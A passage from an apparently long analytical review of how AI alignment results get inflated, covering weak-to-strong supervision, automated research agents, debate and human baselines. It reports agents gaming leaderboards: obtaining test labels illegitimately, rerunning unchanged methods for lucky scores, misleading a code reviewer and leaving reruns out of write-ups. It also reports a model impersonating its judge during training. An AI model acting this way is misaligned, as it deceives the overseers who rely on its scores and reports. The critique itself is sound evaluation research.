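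Sun and colleagues made a stronger claim about an evaluator trained only on easy competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning with this evaluator raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all levels. The result is much less impressive when broken down by difficulty.

| Problems | Before | After | Extra problems solved |
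|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 (238) | 44.1% | 53.8% | 23 |
| Levels 4 and 5 (262) | 14.9% | 16.0% | 3 |
| All (500) | 28.8% | 34.0% | 26 |

Almost all of the improvement came on the kind of problems the evaluator had trained on, and solving three more hard problems could easily be chance. The team also chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels. That choice used correct answers to hard problems, which the method was supposed to do without.

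The evaluator was more useful for choosing between existing solutions. On programming tasks, Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator on introductory problems and had it pick the best of 16 solutions from a 34-billion-parameter model. The number of interview-level problems fully solved rose from 10 of 300 (3.3%) with a single solution to 32 (10.7%) with the evaluator's pick. This is good evidence that the ability to judge solutions can transfer from easy to hard problems, but the evidence that an evaluator can train a better problem-solver is weak.

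The later study by Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty by fitting one number to each question and one to each model, so that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on other easy ones, but its performance deteriorated quickly on the harder half.

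Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated transfer, but the studies are not directly comparable. Kordi's team measured gains over the zero-shot scores of models that already followed instructions, whereas Hase's team compared training on easy data with training on hard data. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any level of difficulty changed the scores very little, so easy data could match hard data there because neither helps much. The MMLU-Pro result is stronger evidence against the original claim, because the benefit shrinks as the questions get harder.

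On GSM8K, training on problems of one difficulty level helped Qwen models on other levels but mostly did not help Llama models. The two families had also differed in the experiments with random rewards, so some of the apparent transfer in Qwen may come from habits or memorized answers. Kordi and colleagues did not test this explanation and can't rule out memorization.

### Whether the tests are too hard

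A test set can also be harder than the cases a claim is about. In Canavan and colleagues' test, the professor's opinions were right only half the time. A real professor's opinion is usually good evidence, so following it would often improve accuracy. They concede that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic. The prompt for that test also did not explicitly let the model say that a claim had no correct answer. Comparing two numbers is much easier than recognizing malware, so the jump in difficulty for the easy-task probe was unusually large. The team did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and its models were much weaker than the best current ones. The difference between 0.67 and 0.87 on the computer commands suggests that a stronger model might do better.

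The tests were lenient in other respects. Most removed one favourable property at a time, while a real task could lack all three. Malicious commands may also be much rarer than 1 in 100. A distraction unrelated to the truth is less harmful than a popular misconception, which points to the wrong answer on the questions where people need help.

The experiments therefore can't show how often these methods would fail in practice. But they show that a high score on a standard benchmark is not enough to trust a method on unlabelled data, even when the task is the same school mathematics. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the method followed some feature other than lawbreaking, the overseer would have no correct labels to reveal the mistake.

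## Automated researchers that optimize the score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, search for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents proposed methods, wrote code, trained models and submitted results for scoring. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, which would mean that weak labels worked almost as well as true ones.

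The agents reached their result by trying many variations and keeping whatever raised the score. This is an efficient way to find both good methods and flaws in the scoring, and an outsider can't tell from the score alone which the agents found.

### The experiment

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. A training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The training data and one test set came from the same collections of human ratings. A second test set came from other benchmarks, to check whether a method still worked out of distribution (on data unlike the training data). PGR included results from both test sets.

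The agents could see only the PGR of the predictions they submitted, not the true labels, and they shared findings and code with one another. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic reports that in a run without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human PGR instead of four. The main run took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

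Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | Idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Find a direction in the student's activations without labels, then reward confident and consistent answers | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Estimate where the supervisor errs and correct its labels with the untrained student's opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Train on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representations | 0.75 |
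| MDL Curriculum | Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Soften the labels that the student finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |

The method at the top, which builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), works like this:

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders, train a CCS probe on every layer, and keep the one with the lowest loss. Use the weak labels to decide which of the probe's two groups means "better".
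2. Compare the probe's verdict on each pair with the weak label. If they agree, give the pair a weight equal to the higher of the two confidences. If they disagree, give it a very small weight, since one of them must be wrong.
3. Fine-tune the student for one pass on pairs drawn according to these weights.
4. Make a small random change to the student's trainable parameters, then the opposite change, and score both versions on 200 unlabelled training pairs. Move towards the version that scored better, and repeat.
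5. Do all this with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The score in step 4 is the average of

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and q is its probability that the other reply is better once the two have swapped places. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the pair scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A student that prefers whichever reply comes first, with a probability of 0.9 both times, scores only 0.16.

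No step uses true labels, and averaging 16 seeds avoids the selection bias of picking the best of 16. But step 4 rewards any confident and consistent preference, including one for longer replies. Farquhar and colleagues made the same objection to CCS itself. The student therefore depends on the weak labels in the earlier steps to learn the right preference, and if the supervisor's errors follow a prominent feature, step 4 could reinforce them.

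The ceiling may also be too low. The student's predictions are an average over 16 models and both orders of the replies. If the ceiling was a single model without this averaging, as in the standard design, then part of the gain that PGR attributes to weak supervision may come from averaging, which might improve any model. With 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, a ceiling two points higher would lower a PGR of 0.93 to about 0.85.

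### What inflates a PGR of 0.97

Wen, Qiu and colleagues did not limit submissions, and they acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is the highest score any agent reached on that set, so it has the same upward bias as the best of ten seeds in the earlier arithmetic.

Some agents selected seeds deliberately. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. This is worse than choosing one lucky model at the end, because each choice carries a little information about the test labels into the next round of training.

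Some agents also obtained test labels by illegitimate means.

Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and the same behaviour appeared. None of the human researchers had predicted this behaviour, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other workarounds.

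Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified entries of this kind, so they don't invalidate the results. That is convincing for an entry whose code openly bypasses the task, but less convincing for selection. A researcher who has seen the scores of many earlier attempts will make better guesses about the next one, and disqualifying entries doesn't remove that advantage. The size of the resulting bias is unknown. Only a very large bias could explain the whole difference between 0.23 and 0.97, but a smaller one could explain the difference between, say, 0.85 and 0.97.

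### Shortcuts that pass the out-of-distribution test

The team also built tasks in which the models judged solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They tried to remove cues that could give away the answers. For code, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty and collected solutions from various language models so that no single model's style would dominate.

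The agents still found clues to the correct answers. On mathematics, one noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose that answer without consulting the supervisor. On code, an agent worked out how to group solutions by the model that had written them, and found which groups were more often correct. Agents also wrote and ran tests to check whether the solutions worked, without using the supervisor or the student.

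A real overseer could use some of these shortcuts, since taking the most frequent answer requires no true labels and anyone with a computer can run a program. So not all of them strictly count as access to ground truth. They are a problem because the experiment is supposed to show what weak supervision can draw out of a strong model, and a method can get a high PGR without using the weak supervision or the strong model. On tasks that no person can check, there may be no program to run, and the most frequent answer may be a common mistake.

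The usual way to catch a shortcut is to test on different data, but this works only if the shortcut fails on that data. The agents' shortcuts kept working on the out-of-distribution tests. The math test used questions from the AIME competition instead of the training collection, and the code test used harder problems from the same collection as the training problems. Both tests changed the questions but probably kept the features that the agents exploited. If the same models wrote solutions to the easy and the hard problems, recognizing which model wrote a solution helps with both.

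This is why Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran the main search on chat preferences, which they considered harder to game, and reserved mathematics and code for checking whether ideas transfer. The agents' methods did well on a separate out-of-distribution test for chat, drawn from other benchmarks, but that result is less reassuring than it would normally be, given what happened on the other two tasks.

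### Transfer to new tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

A better check is to test a finished method on a different task. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two ideas from the chat task to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to tune settings but not to add or remove components.

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

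The 0.94 on mathematics is the study's best evidence that the agents found something real, because lucky seeds on the chat task can't help on mathematics. Still, two ideas are a small sample, and tuning could have inflated the results if the team chose settings by their true scores. The best method recovered only half as much on code, although 0.47 was still about double the best human-tuned result.

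The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. A similar dependence seems to have caused trouble in the last check. The team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

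Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried a method called EM Posterior, which estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the untrained student's prediction. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the corrected label depends almost entirely on the student's prediction. To get that prediction, they asked the student to answer with a single letter, A or B, and measured how strongly it favoured one over the other. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the student's knowledge, and say that letting it reason before answering might have worked better.

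The explanation fits how the method works, but they did not test it. A simpler possibility is that the method depends on features of small models and particular datasets, a tendency they acknowledge in the agents' ideas generally.

Accounts of this trial also differ on which method failed. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder, in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, repeated that the best method had shown no significant effect. But in the full report, the method tested, EM Posterior, has a PGR of 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed on one dataset, and the method that scored 0.97 has not been tested at that scale.

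### Whether the human comparison was fair

On money, it was roughly fair. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their time would have cost $16,800, close to the agents' bill. (This leaves out what the humans spent on computing.)

However, the humans tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents started with the humans' code and results, could invent any method, and kept going for as long as the score rose. A comparison with two people who had the same freedom and the same scoring server would be a better test of research ability.

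MDL Curriculum is another reason to doubt the baseline. It trains on the half of the examples the supervisor is most confident about, then continues on the full set at half the learning rate. One of the human-tuned baselines, training on confident weak labels, is very similar. It is hard to believe that adding a second phase at a lower learning rate raises PGR from at most 0.23 to 0.68. Either the humans had not tuned their version well or selection inflated the agents' result, and either would make the agents' advantage look bigger than it was.

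The agents clearly searched faster than two people could. But the ratio of 0.97 to 0.23 is not a good measure of how much better they are at research, partly because 0.97 is the maximum of a long search and 0.23 is the result of a short one.

### A second study with tighter controls

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, differs in several of these respects. It has no weak supervisor. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Public benchmarks already existed for each behaviour. Each method could use up to about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

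The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. Another copy of Claude read the code of each method before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. For each benchmark, the score was

(trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

so a method got no credit for what the model could already do. The agents then had to raise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't win by doing very well on one. Results of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.37 but a geometric mean of 0.

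Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Some of these hidden benchmarks were fairly close to the originals. For power-seeking, it was a different set of games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing, and for privacy, it was another part of the benchmark they were optimizing. The agents' methods also did better in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another over several turns. This is stronger evidence because nobody used Petri to choose the methods. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

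Anthropic's summary goes too far in stating that the fixes did not degrade general abilities. A method passed the ability check unless a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues point out that each drop is within its margin of error and that the check only rules out a collapse. But if the true effect were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be 1 in 1,024. The tests shared prompts, so they weren't fully independent, but the models probably did get worse at following instructions. A search that keeps the best score among methods that pass would also be expected to produce several drops just small enough to pass.

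The human comparison was larger this time but still uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and their search passed it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so a single benchmark that fails to improve reduces the whole score to zero, which puts people who get only one try at a large disadvantage.

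Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum is biased upwards and that the humans could not iterate, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic's chart for deception is easier to misread. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's ideas. According to the text, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a fairer comparison and would put the best human idea somewhere between 60% and 70%.

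A further experiment suggests that the agents' advantage did not come from their ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached about the same level. The agents could abandon the human idea, so this isn't conclusive, but it fits the view that their main advantage was being able to try again.

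The follow-up also included another trial on production models, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is far more encouraging than the one with Sonnet 4, but the two trials tested different things, because the agent was now optimizing the audit that supplied the final score. Petri was therefore no longer an independent test. An audit can also guide training only where somebody already knows which behaviour is bad.

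### Agents that resubmit until they are lucky

After the follow-up, another Claude monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer about what the method did. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

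The monitor relies largely on agents writing down what they are doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show in its reasoning, but does not assume this will hold for future models. Catching deliberate repeats also does not remove the bias from reporting the best of about 150 noisy scores, which would exist even if no agent cheated.

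The same behavior occurred outside Anthropic. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the research organization Arcadia Impact, in which groups of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. In the first run, one agent decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit that noise. The human researcher had thought the run went well. In another run, the agents had to improve a blog post that a language model graded. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because all the agents were resubmitting the same text in case it got a higher grade by chance. They stopped only briefly when asked, and the same thing happened in a rerun with a different Claude model.

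In the most successful of the three runs, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once. Because the score could no longer measure improvement, they built harder tests of their own and used those to improve their methods. The researchers repeated the run and saw much the same result. The contrast with the other two runs is striking, but three tasks are too few to establish that removing the score improves research.

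In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that agents can also hide this kind of luck in their write-ups. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded gains from outside the task. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

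Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A reader who saw only the write-ups would have attributed gains from random variation to a new method.

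Contamination affected this test too, since a research question can leak into pretraining just as a test question can. Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with an unacknowledged partial copy of the published method, and Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memorization.

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating it detected. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

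Agents behaved differently when their goal was to write a paper rather than raise a benchmark score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

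Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and records and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. Instead, they erred by abandoning promising ideas too quickly, after small, weak tests, and presenting the failures as substantial negative findings. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents showed a trace of score-seeking when they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the AI reviewing tools they consulted.

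This fits the idea that the leaderboard encourages the cheating, but the tasks differed in many other ways and the study had only two main runs. The study also shows a drawback of removing the score. Without a clear measure of progress, these agents could not judge when an answer was good enough, whereas the agents in the April study produced something that worked at least on two tasks.

Chen and colleagues argue that alignment problems with good benchmarks are comparatively safe to automate, because an objective test, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. They contrast these problems with the harder tasks that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, where nobody can easily check the work. The distinction is useful, but the April study also had an objective test, and the agents found several ways to raise the score without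 doing what the test was meant to measure.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated research to be harder to spot than human errors, partly because the agents are under pressure to optimize and partly because they share weights and training data. Nine copies of one model that read each other's findings do not work independently, so if one overlooks a flaw, the others may well overlook it too. The reruns at Arcadia Impact repeated the same failures as well as the same strategies.

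Wen, Qiu and colleagues released their environment, data and code, but no outside team appears to have published a rerun. Similar agents repeating the search might only rediscover the same weaknesses in the scoring. A more informative test would be to freeze the method behind the 0.97, train it with new seeds, and score it once on preference data that no agent has received a score for.

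## Comparisons that depend on a human or model judge

Scoring a frozen method once would remove the advantage of repeated attempts, but some results also depend on the judge. A debate experiment measures how often a judge picks the right answer. A claim that a model beats people requires a human score for comparison, and developers often use one model to judge which of two others gave the better reply. Such comparisons can produce a false positive even if the method has no access to the test labels.

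### Debates about a hidden story

Debate is meant to help judges who know less than the debaters. Researchers usually create this gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Two debaters defended different answers, one of them correct, and could show the judge short excerpts that the software certified as genuine. In the baseline, called consultancy, a consultant argued without an opponent and defended a wrong answer half the time. Most of the participants were student debaters at New York University.

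Debate worked better than consultancy with human debaters but not with GPT-4. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then found a large advantage for debate with model debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy, which had not seen the story, rated most persuasive.

| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
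|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Not measured | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Not measured | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

The hidden story represents knowledge that a superhuman model would have and its overseer would lack. This setup is convenient because one short document contains all the missing knowledge and settles the question. A future model's advantage may instead lie in its reasoning, in which case there may be no document to quote.

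In these experiments, Khan and colleagues used a program that compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched. Without this check, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot. The model judge was less accurate than in a normal debate when it saw only the arguments, and much more accurate when it saw only the quotations. So most of the benefit came from the verified quotations, and the arguments on balance helped the wrong side. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they also relied mostly on quotations.

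The program certifies facts from the document that determines the correct answer, though it doesn't reveal which answer that is. An overseer could check claims about published research in a similar way. But for a conclusion that no trusted source contains, certified quotations would be a form of ground-truth access.

Judges may also have known the stories already. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably trained on them. This is harmless when GPT-4 is a debater, since debaters are supposed to know the story, but it could bias the results when a model is the judge. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48% alone, no better than guessing between two answers, which suggests that it couldn't recall the answers from the questions alone. It could still have remembered more of a story after seeing a quotation from it.

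The human judges' 60% baseline is harder to interpret. Nobody could judge the same story twice, so the baseline came from one batch of 24 questions and the main test used another 47. The 28-point gain is too large to come entirely from differences between the two batches, but its exact size is uncertain.

Both teams also used the answer key to select questions. They kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they tested debate only on questions that people could reliably answer by reading the text. An overseer can't restrict a superhuman model to such questions.

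The debaters' behaviour can leak the answer more subtly. Developers train chat models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that models assigned to argue for the wrong answer often conceded. The concession makes the right answer easy for the judge to find, but a model willing to deceive would not concede. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because concessions are rarer there. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4 acted as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, apparently because it lied badly. By contrast, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

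### What the judge could do without a debate

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added a simpler baseline, in which the judge just answers the question. They tested both baselines on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models as judges.

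Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with having the judge answer directly, debate clearly helped only when the task had an article hidden from the judge, and even then it did not clearly help the weakest judge. Every judge did better still when it could read the article. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate significantly improved GPT-3.5's results (p = 0.037) but not Gemini Pro 1.0's (p = 0.1). The weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did better without debate. Khan and colleagues had seen much the same when they removed the hidden text. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than simpler prompting methods on nine of ten benchmarks.

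These results suggest that much of debate's early success came from giving judges information they lacked. That is useful when a document is too long for the judge to read, but it isn't evidence that debate helps a judge follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

The type of consultancy also affects the comparison. In open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer it believes. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the consultant picked correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84%. The same judge would score 50% if the experimenters assigned the consultant's answers at random. A judge who always agrees provides no oversight, because it would also reward the consultant's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. They also found that debate made judges much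 better at rejecting wrong answers, an advantage that average accuracy can hide.

One stronger baseline is double consultancy, in which the judge hears a case for each answer but the two sides don't respond to each other. It separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal, and it was the strongest baseline in an earlier study described in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Another is letting people chat with an unreliable assistant, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call a trivial strategy in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People in their study did substantially better this way than the assistant did alone or than they had done unaided.

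The scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used for their judges contains another baseline:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

On a measure that penalizes both confident mistakes and wasted time, a judge who says 50% at the start and stops without listening scores −1. Judges did better than that only after human debates, when they averaged −0.89. They averaged −1.24 after human consultancies, −1.20 after GPT-4's debates and −1.16 after its consultancies.

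### Debates with measured beliefs or checkable answers

Later experiments depend less on a hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The two groups started with similar accuracy, so the final ten-point difference is good evidence that debate did better than a single advocate.

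The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues is less clear on this point. The human judges' score rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a consultancy group's fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below chance because many of its members held a false belief. If they had all dropped their beliefs and guessed, the group would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the reported gain. The consultancy group started at about chance, so it could not have improved this way. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges, and with so few people the nine-point difference in final scores is within the margin of error.

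Elasky and colleagues showed their judges both the problem and the proposed solution, with nothing hidden. In the three model pairings where a critic helped, judges accepted bad solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic than with consultancy. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. They suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. An overseer could read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks claims, but would need true labels to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the rule.

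*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, the model received a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which argued against each solution and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The experiment used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train another model as an upper bound for comparison.

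Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The ceiling model reached 77.3%.

The paper reports this as a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 45%, measured from the model trained without a critic. The usual formula measures from the supervisor's performance, which here is the 66.7% of problems the judge solved on its own. By that formula, PGR is 0.56 without the critic and 0.76 with it, so the model outperformed its judge either way. The 45% figure is more demanding because it includes only what debate added to ordinary training.

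Finding either peak requires true answers. Comparing peaks favors the baseline here, because stopping at the wrong moment would do much more harm in ordinary training than in debate. The practical advantage of debate is therefore probably larger than two points. However, debate needed adjusting, because the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length until the team limited the length of critiques. An overseer would notice a critic that always wins, but without true answers would find it hard to tell whether a given limit had made the judge reliable again.

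### How good the human score is

Test conditions can easily lower people's scores. On the hard questions in QuALITY, readers with unlimited time were right 89% of the time, while readers with 45 seconds to look at the story were right less than half the time. QuALITY selected these questions for that contrast, so time limits usually have a smaller effect. Paying a fixed sum per answer can also lower scores, because it rewards answering quickly. And people without a calculator or reference works are at a disadvantage against a model trained on those works.

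In a weak-to-strong experiment with a human supervisor, these details can determine the result. Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example is a person who scored 60% in a hurry and would have scored 66% with more time. With 66% as the baseline, the student's 65% gives a PGR of −0.07 instead of 0.25, and the student no longer outperforms its supervisor. The same doubt applies to the human annotators' 60% on the blog-post task, which was the evidence that ICM had elicited an ability beyond the human level.

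Human scores based on few questions are noisy. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models had overtaken the published human scores. Some of those scores came from only 100 questions, so a score of 94% has a margin of error of about five points. The scores were also based on majority votes of five workers, which can favour people in the comparison. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

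Two baselines that both sound fair can be far apart. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of ARC-AGI-1, the set of reasoning puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-2. Crowd workers averaged 64%, but for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten workers who tried the puzzle solved it. A model that scores 80% is above the first baseline and far below the second. The higher figure doesn't show that any worker was excellent. If every worker had a 64% chance on every puzzle, independently of the others, at least one in ten would almost always succeed. Picking that worker's answer also requires the answer key, as does picking the luckiest of ten random seeds.

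Readers usually can't tell how researchers obtained a human score. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, by Mei, Hsu and colleagues, reviewed 284 papers in which people rated long texts written by models, and found that the papers frequently left out details of the procedure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

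### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Asking a model to forecast future events should avoid leakage, because nobody knows the answers yet. Waiting for those answers takes months, so researchers often ask about past events instead and try to keep later information away from the model. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* claimed that its bot "performs better than experienced human forecasters." Its evidence was a comparison with the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, on 177 events whose outcomes were already known.

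The underlying model's training data ended before these events were decided, and the bot looked up news with a search engine set to exclude later pages. In the forum discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a commenter doubted that a search engine can do this reliably, and tried a search about an Israeli attack on Iran, one of the announcement's examples. A page with an old date can contain a paragraph added after the event. Another commenter complained that the technical report lacked the detail needed to assess the result. The report's author replied that he had screened for leaks more carefully than the critics assumed. He may be right, but readers could not check this if the report didn't describe the screening. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* calls the methodology "highly contested."

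Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many forms of temporal leakage make such results hard to trust, and that even a sound test score may not carry over to real forecasting. The selection of questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone asked in 2023 whether a company would go bankrupt by 2035. If the question already has an answer in 2026, that answer must be yes, so a test made up only of resolved questions reveals it.

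*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the information a model receives from leakage through its weights, which reflect what it learned in training. Researchers can reduce the first kind, but not the second, by reconstructing exactly what was known on a given day. That includes undoing later revisions, because today's database may show a different growth figure for a past quarter than forecasters saw at the time.

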